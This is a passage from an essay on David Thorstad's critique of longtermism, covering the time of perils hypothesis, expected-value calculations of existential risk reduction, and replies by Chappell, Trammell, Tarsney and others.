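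Bernard thinks a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable. If its 18 premises were independent, the conclusion would have a probability of 0.00038% with each premise at 50%, and 0.56% with each at 75%. Bernard warns against taking these figures seriously, since the premises are correlated and some may be unnecessary. The figures also overstate the difficulty for Thorstad's opponent, because many of the premises concern present danger or moral theory, which Thorstad grants for the sake of argument. The five premises about lasting safety, if independent, would have a joint probability of 24% at 75% each, or about 3% at 50% each. Correlation would probably raise both figures, because an AI system able to handle every other danger is more likely to be able to stop a misaligned rival.

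### Does safety require a singularity?

Thorstad addressed the AI argument in an October 2025 interview for the podcast Into AI Safety. He described its popular form as the claim that if AI doesn't kill us, it will become so intelligent so quickly that it will remove all other risks. He said that anyone who attributes such powers to AI has to explain where they come from, and that in practice the explanation is the singularity hypothesis. This hypothesis claims that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. The usual argument is that AI systems will improve their own design and each improvement will speed up the next. Thorstad had already criticised the hypothesis in the paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. In the interview he said that he didn't always see good grounds for thinking that radically superintelligent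 AI was "right on the horizon".

That was fourteen months ago, and AI companies now say that their models write much of their code. AI therefore already does part of the work of improving AI, and Thorstad's scepticism about the timing looks weaker than it did. He had himself warned sceptics against saying that AI would never do something, only for it to do so six months later. The companies' statements don't prove the singularity hypothesis, which also requires growth to keep accelerating as improvements become harder to find.

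Thorstad is right that lasting safety would take extraordinary abilities, but it is less clear that AI has to acquire them suddenly. If reliable AI inspectors, police and biological defences took two centuries to develop, the dangerous period would still be short enough for a 10% cut in risk to be worth thousands of v, given Shulman's figure for the risk that remains afterwards. Fast progress makes a short dangerous period more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the risk afterwards will be low. Bernard's doubts about misuse and about AI staying aligned apply as much now as they did in 2023.

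### What AI safety work is worth

Suppose that AI safety work lowers this century's risk from 20% to 19%. This is worth 10v if the risk in each later century is 0.1%, but only 0.05v, two hundred times less, if it is 20%. The claim that AI safety is astronomically more important than other good causes therefore depends on how low the risk is in later centuries.

It also follows that preventing a takeover by misaligned AI is only part of what needs to be done. In Thorstad's formula, what we do now doesn't affect whether risk later falls. But if aligned AI would cause that fall, work on keeping systems aligned or preventing their misuse may also make it more likely. In the same example, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance that survivors reach lasting safety would be worth about 8v, nearly as much as a one-point reduction in the risk of extinction.

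The rest of the case for reducing existential risk does not depend on the distant future. Thorstad writes in *High risk, low reward* that some work on existential risk may be cost-effective enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and that his arguments do little to challenge such work. In his interview he gave $5,000 as the cost of saving a life through the best global health charities. The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, put spending on AI safety in 2024 at about $180 million, which would save 36,000 lives at that price. With about 8 billion people alive, the AI safety spending would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of everyone being killed by about 1 in 220,000. The comparison is rough, because health charities often save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, and because a catastrophe late in the century would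 kill fewer of the people alive now. Nobody knows whether the spending reduced the risk by that much, but a reduction that small is plausible.

For people alive today, reducing existential risk is also more valuable when the risk is higher. In the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk r by a fraction f is worth fv, where v is the value of one century. Of that, frv comes from the present century and the rest from later ones. A 10% cut is therefore worth 0.02v to the present century if the risk is 20%, but only 0.002v if it is 2%. Thorstad said in the interview that he thinks existential risk is much lower than most people in this debate believe. Lower risk makes reducing it more valuable in his models of the long-term future, but it makes reducing it less valuable for people alive today, as doubters in the public debate have always assumed.

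## How small a chance of lasting safety would be enough

Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall soon and stay low. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that longtermists don't have to prove Thorstad wrong. An expected value averages over every model of the future that deserves some belief, weighted by our credence in each. A model with enough at stake can dominate the average even if it is probably false. Chappell thinks a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough.

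The abstract of Thorstad's 2022 working paper calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". *High risk, low reward* says only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. Chappell thinks neither verdict threatens the astronomical value thesis. A hypothesis that is probably false could still deserve a credence of 10%, and one with inconclusive support might deserve 30%. To show that the stakes are low, Thorstad would have to show that the right credence is close to zero, or that some equally weighty possibility points the other way.

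The usual example has a risk of 20% per century for two centuries and a 10% cut in this century's risk. If the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, the cut is worth 160v, so a 1% credence in that future adds 1.6v to the cut's average value. If the other 99% goes to a permanent risk of 20% per century, that 99% adds only 0.1v. The table shows what other combinations would add.

| Credence in the time of perils | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% | Later risk 0.0001% |
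|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16v | 160v | 16,000v |
| 10% | 1.6v | 16v | 1,600v |
| 1% | 0.16v | 1.6v | 160v |
| 0.1% | 0.016v | 0.16v | 16v |
| One in a million | under 0.001v | under 0.001v | 0.016v |

Chappell is right about the logic. But if later centuries are no better than ours, none of the values in the table are astronomical at a 1% credence in lasting safety. Every figure rises in proportion to the value of safe centuries, so they would have to be worth far more than ours for a 1% credence to produce an astronomical value.

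The average also has to be taken over complete models. A commenter on the 2022 paper warned against combining the danger from one model with the long future from another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% in every century and a 50% chance that it is 0.01% in every century. In the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v at either level of risk, so it is worth 0.1v on average too. Mixing the models gives 50v instead, because it multiplies a tenth of the average risk this century (10%) by the average value of the future (about 5,000v). Uncertainty about the level of risk doesn't help the pessimist unless they give some credence to a future that is dangerous now and safe later.

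### Thorstad's answers

Thorstad had granted much of this in 2022. He told a reader that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong form of the hypothesis, with a very short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards, would on many assumptions make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable. If no later century is better than ours, a credence of one in a million adds 160v only if the later risk is one in ten billion per century, which implies about a trillion years of expected survival. If each safe century is worth a billion of ours, the same credence adds 16 million v even with a later risk of one in a million per century.

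Thorstad's main answer is that longtermists will have to make many such concessions. Suppose the best longtermist project looks 10^15 times better than the best alternative. A credence of 10^-5 in the time of perils reduces that factor to 10^10. Doubts about the moral theory may divide it by ten, and the chance that the future will be bad may divide it by ten again. In a podcast quoted in the comments on Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Thorstad said that longtermists answer each of his arguments by saying their case can withstand the reduction. He doubts that it can withstand all the reductions together.

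How far this strategy gets depends on the starting value. If every century has the same value v, someone certain of a later risk of one in a million starts with 16,000v, which can be divided by ten about four times before it falls to roughly v. For someone equally certain who expects each safe century to be worth a billion of ours, the starting value can be divided by ten about thirteen times.

In December 2025 Thorstad replied to Chappell, objecting to giving a strong claim a substantial probability without much new evidence. Anyone can invent hypotheses with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another. The version of the time of perils hypothesis that longtermists need combines four claims: risk is 10–20% this century, it will drop within a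 few centuries, it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years without exception. Thorstad didn't think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10^-15.

Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread the post, which explained how to reason about several models at once and used 1% as an illustration for readers who already found such a figure reasonable. He added that the paper contained no argument that the probability was negligible. Thorstad replied that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters, and that he calls the arguments inconclusive so that readers can decide for themselves how weak the arguments are.

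### Who has to argue for what

Thorstad and Chappell's dispute about misreading stems from a disagreement about the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks that a strong claim starts with a very low probability, which its defenders must raise by argument. Chappell replies that people disagree about which claims are strong, and that nobody may treat their own starting point as the default. In an earlier post, *X-risk agnosticism*, Chappell accepted that risk might stay constant and high but called this far from certain. Chappell also considers Thorstad's confident claim that interstellar settlement is millennia away to be a strong one.

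Thorstad is right that a credence of 1% needs reasons, and the rules of expected value can't supply them. The case for a credence of 1% or more has to come from mechanisms like those on Shulman's list. But Thorstad's list of four claims makes the hypothesis look less likely than it is. He grants the first for the sake of argument, and the others aren't independent, since anything able to cut risk ten-thousandfold might well be able to keep it low. Mathers pointed out that the hypothesis also differs from the carols because most people want humanity to survive, so they have a reason to try to bring the safe future about.

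Rendall, in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to consider humanity either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. If the probability is 1%, the expected future is at least 100,000 centuries long, and a 10% cut in a 20% risk seems to be worth at least 2,500v. That follows only if the present risk is 20% in the futures that last so long. If humanity was never in much danger in most of those futures, the cut is worth far less.

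### Is lasting danger any less surprising?

A commenter on the 2022 paper argued that the time of perils hypothesis seems improbable only if you ignore the alternatives. Risk can't have been 20% per century throughout history, or we would almost certainly not be here. A pessimist must therefore believe that risk has recently risen a great deal, and that rise accounts for most of the hypothesis's improbability. Risk may then stay high or fall again, and the commenter saw no reason to give a fall less than a 10% chance. Many risks to individuals rise and then fall. A person who recovers from an infection or escapes a gunman usually returns to roughly their earlier chance of dying, and hardly anyone faces a one-in-four chance of death for many periods in a row.

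Another commenter replied that a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety is only one way risk could come down. Risk could also oscillate, wander at random or change in rare jumps, and most of these patterns imply more danger later. The first commenter admitted overlooking oscillation, and accepted that such considerations might lower the starting probability to between 10% and 0.1%. Both thought a serious estimate would require looking at technology.

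If the risk was 0.01% in most centuries but returned to 20% in one of every hundred, the 10% cut would be worth about 8v instead of 160v. The comparison with individuals supports expecting only a return to the earlier level of risk. Ord's estimate of natural risk, 0.01% per century, is a reasonable guess at that level, and the first commenter found it hard to believe that risk would fall even ten times below where it started. So this argument might justify a 1% credence that risk will later fall to 0.01%, which adds 1.6v, but it gives no reason to expect a risk of one in a million.

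### Risk that falls slowly

Toby Crisford, commenting on Chappell's post, argued that believers in the time of perils can also be charged with overconfidence, even though a sceptic whose credence in it is 10^-20 sounds absurdly sure. If both are asked for the chance of extinction in the fiftieth century, assuming humanity gets that far, the sceptic can say one in a thousand. The believer has to give a tiny number, because a very long future requires almost every century to be almost perfectly safe. Chappell suggested that the risk could be one in a thousand in the fiftieth century and then halve every century. Crisford answered that it would then be about 10^-18 by the hundredth century.

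The believer's small number is a less bold claim than it looks, because reaching the fiftieth century would itself be strong evidence of safety. Suppose we start with a 10% credence in two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% a century, and a 90% credence in a permanent risk of 20% a century. Humanity would almost never reach the fiftieth century if the risk stayed at 20%. If it did, we should be more than 99.9% sure that the risk had fallen, and put the risk in that century at about 0.015%.

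Crisford soon withdrew the objection for another reason. The expected value of the future can be unlimited even if the risk in century N falls only in proportion to 1/N, rather than halving every century. If the risk is 1/(N + 4), it is 20% this century, one in six in the next and about 1% in the hundredth, and the chance of surviving N centuries is 4/(N + 4). That chance shrinks towards zero, so extinction is certain eventually, but the sum of these chances over all centuries has no limit, and neither does the expected value. Believing in this pattern never requires an implausibly low estimate of the risk, because a civilisation that has lasted N centuries has evidence that its risk isn't much higher than 1/N.

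But the sum grows extremely slowly. Over the first million centuries it reaches only 49v, and a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 1.2v. If the value of a century grows linearly, the same cut is worth about 100,000v over that period. The rate at which risk declines matters as well. If the risk in century N is 20% divided by N, which makes it 10% in the next century and 0.2% in the hundredth, the cut is worth about 1,700v even with constant value. So the pessimist doesn't need a sudden drop in risk, but a gradual decline produces very large values only if it is fairly fast or later centuries are better than ours.

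### The "moral mathematics"

In a companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies similar reasoning to published estimates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10^16 lives, so that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^8 lives. Thorstad replies that the risk in this calculation is the total over a billion years, which no generation controls. For humanity to have even a one in 10^8 chance of lasting that long, existential risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century.

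The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%. On their most favourable model, each year of life saved costs between 12.5 cents and $5. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century and assumes that the spending affects only this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health work.

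Third, Thorstad argues that longtermists confuse the number of people the universe could support with the number who will live. Fertility has fallen as countries have grown richer. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), answers that these corrections are far too small to matter much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that after we avert one catastrophe, nothing else kills us before we get there. Together these probabilities divide the value of averting it by 100. If there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10^52 people, a factor of 100 hardly matters. A 1% chance that people will choose to fill the available space only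 divides the value by another 100. Even a civilisation that lasted 10,000 years might create enormous value with digital minds.

Thorstad could accept the multiplication and still ask where the 10% figures come from. One commenter noted that the case now relies on a technology that removes every other risk and on a population growing immensely, which makes it less attractive to anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that any doubt about whether probability falls as fast as value rises will restore the huge expected value. Another commenter replied that larger promised rewards commonly have lower expected payoffs, and saw no reason for astronomical rewards to be an exception.

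Bentham's Bulldog also claims that the expected value of the future is infinite. But if any chance of an infinite reward makes an option infinitely valuable, every option has infinite value and expected value can't be used to rank them. Thorstad adds in a footnote to *High risk, low reward* that the region of space humanity could ever reach is finite.

### Trammell's claim that the answers already existed

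Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the growth-model paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, made a stronger claim in a May 2025 reply to Mathers. He wrote that every important argument in Thorstad's papers against longtermism was "refuted pretty unambiguously before it was written".

Trammell's detailed example is another of Thorstad's papers, *The Scope of Longtermism*. It argues that the best option is rarely best because of its long-term effects, since most effects fade, are too hard to predict, or depend on options nobody has thought of. Trammell says Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had already answered this in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They argued that a dollar spent on improving asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long term as a dollar given to the best global health charity does in the short term. Anyone with a dollar to give can give it to asteroid monitoring,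 so longtermism holds for every such decision, even if most other projects have unpredictable effects.

This is a fair reply to the claim that longtermism rarely applies if the comparison with global health is right, but for a pessimist that comparison may not hold. As one commenter observed, detecting asteroids protects little if AI is likely to destroy us first. According to Thorstad's companion paper, a risk of 20% per century reduces Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10^14 lives in an Earthbound future to 4 × 10^10, or 2,500 times fewer. Trammell mentioned his objection to the time of perils paper only in a footnote, where he said he had emailed it to Thorstad, who had been too busy to consider it. His comment therefore doesn't show that anyone had refuted that paper in advance.

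### Relying on minuscule probabilities

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has averaged over competing assumptions, as Chappell asks. He compares spending a million dollars to provide 10,000 years of healthy life for certain with spending it to slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He assumes that humanity then spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. According to Thorstad, the second option is better if the risk of extinction is below about 1.34% per century. When Thorstad adds the assumption that settlers take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, the threshold drops to 0.145%.

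Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value and doesn't mind acting on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On some plausible views of the world, though, the case depends heavily on such probabilities. Philosophers call a willingness to base decisions on them "fanaticism".

Whether the pessimist's case is fanatical depends on who is acting. With a credence of 1% in the time of perils, a worldwide effort that cut this century's risk by 10% would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of making the difference between extinction and lasting safety, and people buy insurance against less likely events. A donor who cut the risk by one part in a million would have a chance of about 1 in 600 million. That is below the one in a million or so at which the mathematician Émile Borel recommended ignoring probabilities, but well above the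 philosopher Bradley Monton's limit of 5 in 10^16. Thorstad warns that the chance could fall below even Monton's limit once we factor in doubts about the size of the present risk, the time of perils and the correct moral theory.

### Demanding duties and discount rates

*High Risk, Low Reward* draws four philosophical consequences. The first two are that if risk is high and stays high, the case for longtermism is weaker and reducing existential risk matters less than many pessimists think. The other two concern the demands of morality and the discounting of future benefits. Critics often complain that consequentialism, the view that we ought to do whatever has the best consequences, demands too much, because it would have us give away much of what we own to help the poor. Longtermism seems to make this problem worse, since we should then spend our wealth on preventing extinction if risk is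 high, or invest it for future people if risk is low, even at the expense of people in need today. Thorstad points out that if risk is high and stays high, neither use of our wealth does as much good, so consequentialists may be free to help people alive today.

Economists often discount future benefits by several per cent a year. Some philosophers have defended giving less weight to future well-being as a way of resisting longtermism, but many others can't see why someone's welfare should matter less because of when they live. Thorstad's pessimist doesn't need to assume that it does. A risk of 20% per century already works like a discount rate of about 0.2% a year, because the future people may never exist. Over 10,000 years, this risk divides the value of a benefit by about five billion.

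Chappell's objection applies here too. If we assign a 1% chance to the risk being 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, the chance that anyone will be alive in 10,000 years is at least 0.6%. A benefit at that date then counts about thirty million times as much as it would if we were certain that the risk would stay at 20% per century forever. Consequentialists can therefore use pessimism to reject duties to the distant future only if they are very confident that the danger will last.
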